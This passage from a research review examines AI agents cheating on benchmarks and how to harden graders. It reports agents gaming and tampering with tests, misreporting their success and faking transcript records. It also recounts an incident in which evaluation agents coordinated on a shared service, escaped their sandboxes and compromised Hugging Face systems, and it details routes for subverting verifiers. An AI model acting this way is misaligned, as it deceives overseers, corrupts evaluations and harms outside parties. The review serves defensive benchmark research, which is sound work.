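Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models on SpecBench. These findings conflict partly because the benchmarks measure different things. ImpossibleBench counts an attempted cheat only if it succeeds, which takes skill, while on SpecBench any failure to combine features widens the gap. Neither benchmark isolates a model's willingness to cheat.

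Gabor and colleagues compared ten models and found no significant trend in cheating rates by release date, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models may simply cheat on harder tasks instead.

Evidence on difficulty supports that caution. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, all thirteen models cheated more. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, though the smallest individual increases could be due to chance. Cheating rates also jumped at the first step whose result the agent could not check itself. Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks, as the effort model above would predict.

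A fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve, so a falling rate of gaming on it is weak evidence about how a new model will behave on tasks near the limit of its ability.

### Instructions not to cheat

In an early test, asking models not to cheat did little to stop reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), in a table that Rogero reprints. With the original prompt, 80% of runs involved reward hacking. The rate stayed at 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and was 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. METR also found that the models disavowed reward hacking when asked about it, so ignorance of what users wanted does not explain the behaviour.

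Later models respond better, at least to specific instructions. Roth and colleagues varied how much they told agents about the planted folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed files in the folder.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
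| Do not exploit an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second row the most realistic, because designers cannot name an exploit they do not know about. Even an exact prohibition sometimes failed. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule against reading the files might still allow running them.

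On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt, but o3's rate was still 33% with the strictest prompt. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help worked much better, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about valid methods reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points.

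### Cheating in evaluations of new models

Cheating also distorts the tests that developers and governments use to measure a model's capabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test set.

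In June 2026, while estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks had no data left. METR considered none of these figures robust, but other evidence led it to believe that the model was not far more capable than its rivals.

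Britain's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, found that every model it examined for cheating in cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. The models AISI tested did not reliably admit cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In Thaman's experiment, by contrast, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their cheats, often by saying that the shortcut was more efficient.

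### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents trying to cheat on an evaluation broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of agents' ability to exploit software flaws. Each agent had to submit a secret string, called a "flag", that it was supposed to get only by exploiting the flaw specified in the task. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied instead on isolating each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access.

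Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The sandboxes shared one internal service, which the agents used to fetch software packages. Agents also used it as a message board, then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. They found exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and then compromised parts of its production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

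The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But the agents believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. On this account, they were trying to forge evidence that they had earned the flags. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which does not fit the idea that each agent was simply maximising its own score.

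The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they did falsify some records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had faked the record of a command or its output. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues report altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

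OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents had been leaving messages in the package service since May and gained administrator access to it in late June. An alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but they decided it did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, and it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent controls, because a single shared service had undone both the separation between agents and the barrier to the internet.

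### Training on successful cheats

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden copy. The agent gained access to the copy, submitted it as its own work and received the reward. Both this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

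Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models is consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same initial training, but developers then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's cheating rate was 13.9%, against 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. A 2026 comparison by the Qwen Team tested training with and without a block on reward hacking, and Rogero also cites it as some evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. In the team's experiments, penalising specific patterns of cheating during training reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

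Learning to cheat on some tasks can also change how a model behaves on others. Rogero describes a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. The model is then following instructions when it cheats, so training does not reward disobedience. Researchers do not fully understand why inoculation prompting works, and the method has known gaps.

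Giving a model good values beforehand may not prevent reward hacking either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models that had gone through character training, which aims to instil chosen rules or values, still reward hacked after further training on coding tasks with exploitable tests.

### From tempting tasks to ordinary use

Many of these benchmarks offer a shortcut on every task or leave no honest way to pass. Ordinary work does so less often, so the overall rate of cheating depends on how common such tasks are. Suppose that one task in twenty has tests that honest work cannot pass, close to the share of defective problems in EvilGenie. If an agent cheats on half of these and on 1% of the rest, its overall rate is

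0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 3.5%.

More than 70% of its cheating would come from the defective tasks, so fixing the tests could reduce cheating more than switching to a model that cheats somewhat less.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Rates measured in a bare research set-up may therefore be higher than the same model's rates in a product.

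Evidence from real sessions is scarcer. Rogero reports on an August 2026 Transluce study of transcripts of people working with coding agents. The study found high rates of agents overstating their success and of agents weakening monitoring and review. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained behaviour that Transluce classed as severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential. That figure is not comparable with the benchmark rates, because an agent that overstates its success is trying to persuade the user and may never have tampered with a test.

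## The routes by which an agent can influence its own verdict

Suppose a benchmark task asks an agent to repair the faulty date function. The agent receives the code in a container, and after the repair a scoring program runs hidden tests and records a pass or a fail. Zheng and colleagues divide such an evaluation into six phases and define seven integrity dimensions, conditions that must hold for the score to be trusted. Six of these conditions concern who can see or change what, and the seventh, semantic adequacy, concerns whether a pass means that the agent did the intended work.

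### One evaluation, phase by phase

During setup, the evaluators build the container and copy in the code. If they mistakenly leave the expected day counts in a folder, or keep the project history that contains the official fix, the agent can later copy the answer. *Observation integrity* requires that protected material stay hidden from the agent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and found that confirmed cheating clustered around a few routes, especially reference solutions left in project history.

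While the agent works, it can change anything its account and tools allow. *Authority integrity* requires that it control no part of the check, such as the tests or the program that runs them. This requirement can fail in places that no task author can see. In a task based on the game Civilization VI, the agent's account could not write to the folder for graded answers. The agent discovered that the service managing its container, which appears in none of the task's files, accepted commands from inside the container without a password. It used the service to put an answer in the folder. The verifier rejected the answer, but every benchmark that uses the same sandbox configuration has the same vulnerability.

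*Handoff integrity* requires that the agent's work reach the check only in the declared form. The date task needs one source file. If the evaluators copy the whole folder, the agent can include a settings file that changes how the tests run. Even a narrow handoff can let tampering through, as happened when the theorem-proving agent put its harmful setting in an accepted file.

The agent has stopped by the time the check computes the outcome, but its code may still be running. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The program included code to rewrite the verifier's model of the robot, making the robot almost weightless so that nearly any movement would satisfy the physics. The record of the agent's actions showed only edits to its own files, because the tampering would happen when the verifier ran the program.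 The check also needs sound *failure handling*, meaning that it counts crashes, timeouts and malformed output as failures.

Next, the system collects the score. *Reward provenance* requires that the recorded score come only from the check. If the date benchmark reads its score from a file in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can put a perfect score there in advance.

Finally, the evaluators may release logs or feedback and start another run. *Release and reset integrity* covers what the agent learns from the feedback and what one run leaves behind for the next. A message that names the failing dates lets the agent special-case them on its next attempt. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that after a user told an agent the first six characters of the correct answer, the agent invented a constant with no justification except that it produced a result starting with those characters.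 The message board that OpenAI's agents kept in a package service also violated release and reset integrity, because it carried notes from run to run.

Even if all six conditions hold, a date benchmark that tests only twelve dates will pass a function that works only on those dates.

### Eight recurring flaws and the BenchJack audit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, started from the benchmark's design instead. They reviewed known incidents and sorted the underlying mistakes into eight classes. One mistake can break several conditions, so the classes do not match the seven dimensions one to one. Zheng and colleagues worked out which dimensions each class can affect.

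| Flaw class | Example | Dimensions it can break |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Agent and tests share a container | Observation, authority, handoff, reward provenance, release |
| Answers shipped with the task | The answer file is in the public code repository | Observation; sometimes semantic adequacy |
| Evaluator executes the agent's input | The scorer runs a text answer as code | Handoff, then authority; sometimes reward provenance |
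| AI judge open to instructions | The answer tells the judge to mark it correct | Handoff, semantic adequacy; sometimes authority |
| Weak text matching | A list of every likely answer passes | Semantic adequacy; sometimes failure handling |
| Gaps in scoring logic | A scoring error does not count as a failure | Failure handling, semantic adequacy; sometimes handoff or reward provenance |
| Trust in untrusted output | The score comes from a report the agent's code can write | Handoff, then reward provenance; authority; sometimes failure handling |
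| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights it does not need | Observation, authority, release, semantic adequacy; or none |

A shared container or an administrator account matters only if the agent can use it to reach something that affects the verdict or to break a rule of the task.

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The coding agent maps how the evaluation works and where the tested agent's output enters it. It then searches the code for the eight flaws, and finally writes an exploit that tries to get the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real run.

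BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and command-line work. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes different kinds of tasks. The exploit there worked on all the database tasks but not on the whole set. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks.

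Most of these flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The flaws that affected every task explain the near-perfect scores, since a single flaw in a shared scoring system can make thousands of tasks exploitable. The most common causes of the successful exploits were missing isolation and trust in untrusted output. The scores show what a determined attacker with the source code can do, but they don't measure how often ordinary agents exploit these flaws.

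Flaws in individual tasks are harder to fix than flaws in the software that runs them, because no single repair can close them all. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways past the verifier in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, and confirmed that 331 were exploitable through flaws in the tasks themselves.

### What repeated patching achieved

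Blocking known exploits can leave a benchmark open to others. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and the original exploits' success rate fell almost to zero. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, they found that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

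The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues put them through three rounds of patching and renewed attack. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, so some may still exist. The four also had better designs to begin with, including stronger isolation and results in a fixed format. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs a redesign if the agent shares its environment with the evaluator.

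*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its method also alternates between an attacking agent and a repairing agent. On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics chips, the method cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0% without making honest solutions fail. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate for documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. Repairs made against a weaker attacker also helped against stronger ones. After repairs against a weaker model that had read the verifiers, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench.

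Luo and colleagues patched one SWE-bench Pro task by removing the official fix from the project's history, and replaying the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. They therefore distinguish closing a route, which a replay can confirm, from making the information inaccessible, which has to be tested with new attempts by agents that are free to look elsewhere. Even those attempts can only show that particular agents did not find another way within the budget.

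### Chains of small flaws

An agent often needs more than one flaw to influence its own verdict. Zheng and colleagues examined 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones. Three people reviewed each run, marked where any exploit began and ended, and listed in order the conditions it broke. They found cheating in 314 runs (69%), with 419 separate exploits in total.

The sample behind the 69% is better evidence of how exploits unfold than of how common they are, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The sample contained only 55 of 23,648 available runs on SkillsBench and 18 of 7,834 on ClawsBench, and the rest came from the maintainers' checks of Terminal-Bench 3. Zheng and colleagues kept only runs with complete records, and they included exploits that someone had asked the agents to attempt.

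The first and last links differed in 110 exploits, and in 106 of these they belonged to different dimensions. Breaches of observation integrity began 69 chains and completed 4, while breaches of reward provenance or failure handling began 5 and completed 77. In the most common chain, with 24 cases, an agent gained control of something that belonged to the check and then made it the source of the score. In another 21 cases, the agent used that control to cause a failure that the system accepted as a pass. A scoring system that takes scores only from a protected source and never counts a failure as a pass would therefore stop many chains at the last step.

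The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents generally did legitimate work before trying an exploit. This is consistent with the higher cheating rates on harder tasks, though the reviewers did not try to infer motives. It also means that neither inspecting the container at the start nor reading the final answer would reliably reveal what happened in between.

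### Infrastructure records and transcripts

An agent can complete a flawed task honestly, so anyone judging a run needs to know whether the agent used the flaw. BenchShield collects records from the system around the agent, such as which files entered the check and where the score came from. It combines these with the agent's recorded actions, and AI auditors examine questions that the records alone cannot settle.

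Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 60 tasks where a static reading of the files could not show whether the agent had cheated. For each task they planned a run of the reference solution, an honest run by a live agent, and a replay of a known exploit. Of the 180 planned runs, 144 could take place. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of them and was right in 121, which gives the published accuracy of 96%. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as errors would lower it to 84%. BenchShield wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating, but it did not classify any of the exploit runs as clean.

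For comparison, a language model judged runs from only the task, the transcript and the final result. Its accuracy was 36%. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the runs with cheating and flagged 62.5% of those without. This test used a separate sample of 40 runs, so the 60-point difference in accuracy does not measure exactly what the infrastructure records add. The model also did worse than a coin toss, so its result may partly reflect the particular prompt and sample.

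Bercovich and colleagues obtained much better results from transcripts. With a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 detected 82% of the cheats when given the agent's reasoning and 44% when given only its actions and outputs. Their agents were instructed to cheat, which may have made the cheating more obvious. Together, the two results suggest that transcripts are useful evidence but much less reliable without the agent's reasoning. Transcripts also cannot show what happens after the agent stops, such as the tampering with the robot model.

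### Six isolation measures

Preventing an exploit is better than detecting it, and many benchmarks already use some form of isolation. Zheng and colleagues assessed six common measures separately, using the 419 recorded exploits from 178 task packages (tasks together with their files and settings). A package counted as fixed for one kind of exploit only if the measure would have made every recorded exploit of that kind impossible.

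| Measure | Share of exposed packages fixed |
|---|---|
| Run the verifier in a separate environment | 82–95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hide the verifier's files until grading | Most of the same effect on observation |
| Give the agent an account without administrator rights | About half on observation and authority |
| Make task files read-only | About a third on authority |
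| Restrict system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Block outgoing network access | 2% |

Running the verifier in a separate environment was by far the most effective measure, and the only one that also helped with release and reset. It works because the verifier no longer starts with the files, programs and settings the agent left behind. Making files read-only does much less, since an agent can often change the surrounding software instead or put the exploit in the work it delivers.

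These figures come from tracing past exploits through each measure, not from rerunning the agents. An agent that found one route closed might have looked for another, as happened with the leftover test file. The figure for network blocking is low partly because most exploits in the sample were local. In a robot-modelling task that Luo and colleagues repaired, three models had downloaded the reference description from different places, so only a general block on external access closed the leak. After the repair, one of nine new attempts passed, and it used no exploit.

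None of the six measures fixed semantic adequacy or failure handling in any package. Both depend on how the check interprets what it receives, while isolation changes only who can access the check.

### Why a copied answer earns the same score

The data-matching task shows the limit for semantic adequacy. An agent receives noisy billing records from a telecommunications company and has to work out which ones belong to the same customer (entity resolution). It submits a file that groups the records. An isolated verifier compares the groups with hidden labels and runs ten tests of the file's structure and accuracy.

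One of the two agents described earlier inferred the groups, and the other copied the labels from the benchmark's public repository. Both agents' files arrived through the declared handoff and passed all the tests.

The verifier was right that the groups in both files were accurate. But the benchmark was meant to measure whether an agent can match records, and a file of groups doesn't show how the agent obtained them. Moving the verifier to another machine would not change that. Blocking the network would have stopped this download, but the same file would still pass if an agent remembered the labels from training or found them another way.

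BenchShield deals with this by attaching a question to the submission about whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them from published labels. An AI auditor then looks for the answer in the evidence from the run. This makes the judgement explicit, but the result is only as reliable as the auditor and its evidence. Alternatively, the benchmark could require the matching program itself and run it on new records, which would directly test the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

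A check can also be inadequate because it requires too little. Bercovich and colleagues found that the most common kind of exploit was a hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no meaningful logic. It appeared in 2,243 of their 3,632 confirmed cheating runs.

### Failing closed

Failure handling is a much older problem. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes "failing open" as falling back to a less secure state when an error occurs. It cites 1975 work on computer protection and gives the usual motive as keeping a system working and avoiding support costs. In one of its examples, a network switch that normally sends each message only to its recipient may start broadcasting every message to everyone if an attacker overfills its address table.

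Benchmarks can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that the scoring program of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, caught any error during scoring and returned no score. Later code did not treat the missing score as a failure. A submission could therefore avoid failing by causing an error in the scorer, even if the scorer ran on a separate machine. The remedy is to count only an explicit, well-formed pass as a pass. Wang and colleagues also recommend running an agent that submits nothing. Any task that gives it a score above zero has a flaw in its scoring logic.

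A timeout needs more care, because either the agent or the check may have run out of time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, reports that the benchmark still grades whatever state an agent leaves when its time runs out, and that 11.8% of these runs pass. This is not failing open, because a working check has examined the result. If the check itself times out, the run should not pass, because the result has not been verified.

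Some failures are not the agent's fault. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure failures such as crashed sandboxes and interrupted services. Counting all of these against the agents would have greatly understated their performance. Houlamy and colleagues treat a crash in the environment that runs the agent's code as a failed test, but a fault in the surrounding infrastructure invalidates the attempt, which then gets no verdict.

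Leaving out invalid attempts is safe only if the agent cannot cause them. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and can crash the infrastructure on 20 of the 40 it would have failed. If the evaluators drop those 20, its score rises from 60% to 75%, even though no failed task counts as a pass. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against silently removing crashed tasks from the total. Evaluators can rerun them and report how many still have no verdict.

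## Separating the work, the test run and the judgement

Moving the verifier into its own environment closes most of the routes that Zheng and colleagues traced. One remains because a verifier usually has to run the agent's code to grade it, and the running code can falsify the result, for example by printing a false report that every test passed.

A check that only reads files avoids having to run the agent's code. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent studies a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file, which a grader can compare with the right moves without executing anything. But a grader normally has to call a date function to find out whether it counts correctly.

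### Programming-contest graders

Programming contests had this problem long before AI agents existed. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) surveys attacks on the software that grades contestants' code, with many examples from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. Since 2010 the IOI has combined each contestant's code and a small grader into one program. In Mareš's example, the grader picks a secret number between 0 and a million, and the contestant's code must find it in at most 20 questions of the form "is it less than x?", which is just enough if each question halves the range. The grader answers the questions and counts them.

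The contestant's code shares memory with the grader, so it can reach the secret and the counter. Even without knowing where they are, it can save a copy of the grader's whole state, ask its questions and restore the copy, which also resets the count. The organisers gave the grader's internals cryptic names, disguised its input file and marked genuine output with a secret string, but some contestants still cheated. Mareš considers a proper security boundary inside a single process impossible. He recommends checking answers outside the sandbox after the contestant's program has stopped. If the task needs a dialogue, a separate grader process can exchange messages with the program.

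The standard compile command the IOI published for its 2024 contest still combines a grader file with the contestant's file. This need not expose any answers, because Mareš's design allows such a file to pass inputs and outputs along if the checking happens elsewhere.

Universities have a similar problem with students' homework. Gast, Felix and colleagues, in *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*, examined 11 grading systems in use between October 2023 and February 2024. Most ran student code in containers or virtual machines, and one ran its checks in a different container from the student's code. The researchers compromised all 11, but they also counted stolen test cases and leaked personal data as compromises, so the result doesn't show that students could have forged grades on every system.

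### What common benchmark arrangements still trust

A contestant submits one program, while an agent may submit a whole environment it has modified. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed how existing frameworks handle this. The table lists what the verdict still depends on in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Example | What the verdict still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run in the agent's container | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Every file, tool and process the agent left there |
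| Same container, separate user accounts | METR's Task Standard | The agent's environment, plus the barrier between accounts |
| Scorer outside, tests in the agent's sandbox | Inspect AI, in typical use | Measurements taken in a place the agent has changed |
| Fresh container, verdict read from a log | SWE-bench | A log that the submitted code can write to |
| Separate verifier | DeepSWE v1.1 | Test reports from an environment where the submitted code runs |
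| Restricted worker inside the verifier | Harbor's Rewardkit Worker | File permissions, the container image and the kernel |

Harbor (2026), the framework that runs both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks, announced its separate verifier in May. The task's author lists the files to copy into the verifier's sandbox, and everything else, including running processes, stays behind. Harbor's *Environment variables* page now labels this mode the default. According to *Results and artifacts*, Harbor also stops the agent's container before collecting evidence from any supporting services, so that leftover processes cannot interfere.

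This removes the altered tools and background programs. But DeepSWE's verifier then applies the agent's patch and runs the tests on it. The patch can add files to the test environment, and the submitted code can change the result the test program reports.

In October 2026 Harbor proposed a further barrier, the Rewardkit Worker. Harbor's *Reward Kit* is a package for writing verifiers, which record their scores in a file. The Worker lets these verifiers run submitted code under an account with few privileges, so the code cannot read the expected answers or write the score. Terminal-Bench began adopting the Worker in November.

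Houlamy and colleagues, who built a rival design, point out that the Worker leaves the answers in the container where the submitted code runs, so code that gained administrator rights there could read them. They add that all of a task's test cases share that container, and that each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and which of its outputs to trust. A grader that accepts the submitted program's exit code as proof of success would still fail open.

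### Locking the evaluator

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what two simpler protections achieve separately and together. Their agents tried to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image recognition and sentiment analysis. Each agent's workspace held the training script, the evaluation script and the data. One protection locked the evaluator by scoring the model with a clean copy of the evaluation code from outside the workspace. The other blocked the training code from reading test data. The lock serves the independence condition from the first section, and the read block serves secrecy.

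A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating and, with no protection, succeeded at both in every run. The lock stopped only the tampering and the read block stopped only the leak, but together they stopped both. The experiment also included agents told only to improve the metric. They tampered with the evaluation in half of their runs but never read test data during training. When the evaluator was locked, none of their tampering succeeded.

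The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The experiment used two small, old models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, and the rate is an average across two agent designs. Any edit to the evaluation script also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The file log could miss reads by other programs that the training code started.

Locking lengthened the median run by 25–31% for these agents. When the agent changed nothing, both protections together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the difference to active agents triggering more evaluation rounds, each with its own trusted checks.

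### Split verification, step by step

Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench, a grading framework, on the assumption that submitted code has complete control of the environment where it runs. Their design, split verification, separates working on the solution, running it and judging it.

Their main example is a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to extend the ABS interpreter, the program that executes ABS code, so that a slice can skip characters. The expression "abcdef"[::2] takes every second letter and should return "ace". In the original benchmark, a single test file contains the expression, the expected "ace" and the comparison, and all of it runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench divides the job as follows:

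1. **Capture.** The agent changes the interpreter in its own container, where it can try out any expressions it likes. After the container stops, SplitBench compares the folders meant for the agent's work with the original versions and records every changed file. It leaves out test files and compiled leftovers.
2. **Replay.** SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there.
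3. **Challenge.** A trusted program called the Oracle, which runs outside this environment, releases a list of expressions. The list includes "abcdef"[::2] but not "ace".
4. **Run.** A small program called the adapter gives each expression to the interpreter and returns whatever comes out. It contains no expected answers and makes no judgement.
5. **Validation.** SplitBench checks that the returned data has the permitted form and size.
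6. **Comparison.** The Oracle compares each returned value with the expected one. A single wrong value fails the attempt.

The capture step defeats the replaced download utility from the first section, because that utility was outside the folders meant for the agent's work and would never reach the environment where the tests run. The captured files could also be malicious, so SplitBench reads them in a container with no network access, without executing any of them.

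The submitted interpreter could print "all tests passed", or take over the adapter and return arbitrary values. The message has no effect, because the Oracle ignores reports of success and compares the value returned for each expression with its own copy of the answer. To forge a pass, the code would have to return "ace" for an expression that it first sees during the test. If the tests are thorough, producing all the right values amounts to solving the task.

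Converting the ABS task took about 560 lines of code for 12 original tests with 109 inputs. The Oracle's part consists of two functions. One prepares the challenges and keeps the matching answers on the trusted side, and the other compares the results. The comparison is deterministic and SplitBench stores the evidence, so anyone with the comparison function and the evidence can recompute a verdict later.

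### A narrow channel for evidence

The submitted code can send the judge only its returned data, so that data is also the code's best means of attack. SplitBench accepts one value in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, and limits its total size, the fields it may contain and the contents of each field.

In one of the conversions, the Oracle used a number from the submitted code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. An AI reviewer found the flaw, and Houlamy and colleagues then put every Oracle under a memory limit. If the evidence makes the Oracle crash or hang, that test case fails.

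The evidence also contains no test case label. SplitBench adds the label itself, which it can do because it started the environment for each case and reads the result directly from that environment. Code that has taken over an adapter therefore can't pass off one case's output as another's.

SplitBench runs each case in a fresh environment, which it deletes afterwards. A Terminal-Bench task shows why this is needed. The task asks for one file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python side first and the C side second in the same container, so the Python side can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. This attack fails in SplitBench because the two sides run in separate environments.

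The agent gets no results back either. Mareš calculates how much a contest program could reveal through ordinary feedback. If the contest system reports memory use between 1 and 256 megabytes, a program can encode 8 bits about a hidden input by choosing how much memory to use. Its running time, in tenths of a second up to a five-second limit, can encode another 5. Each submission can therefore reveal 13 bits per test case, enough to include the input's size and other basic facts about it.

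### Converting two existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. AI agents did most of the work, at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent wrote each conversion and a second tried to break it. The second found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67. Dividing a test correctly therefore takes more than moving its answers to another file.

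To check whether the new graders gave the same verdicts as the originals, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then ran both graders on the same submitted files. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added tests, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. In five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. The last involved a program whose behaviour depended on timing.

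The comparison omits seven submissions that SplitBench rejected outright because two conversions wrongly disallowed a certain kind of file link. Counting those as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%. The comparison also omits five tasks whose original tests need something that copying the files does not preserve, such as a server the agent left running.

Before accepting a conversion, the team also ran attacks that tried to tamper with its grading. The original graders accepted 230 of these 429 attacks and SplitBench accepted none. These results show how easily submitted code can fool the original graders. They are weaker evidence that SplitBench resists tampering, because the team accepted only conversions that rejected every attack run against them.

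### Attacks with full knowledge of the grader

In a stronger test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each converted task without solving it, once knowing only SplitBench's general design and once with access to the adapter's and Oracle's code. It never had the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the rest ended as follows.

| Outcome | General design only | Full grading code |
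|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

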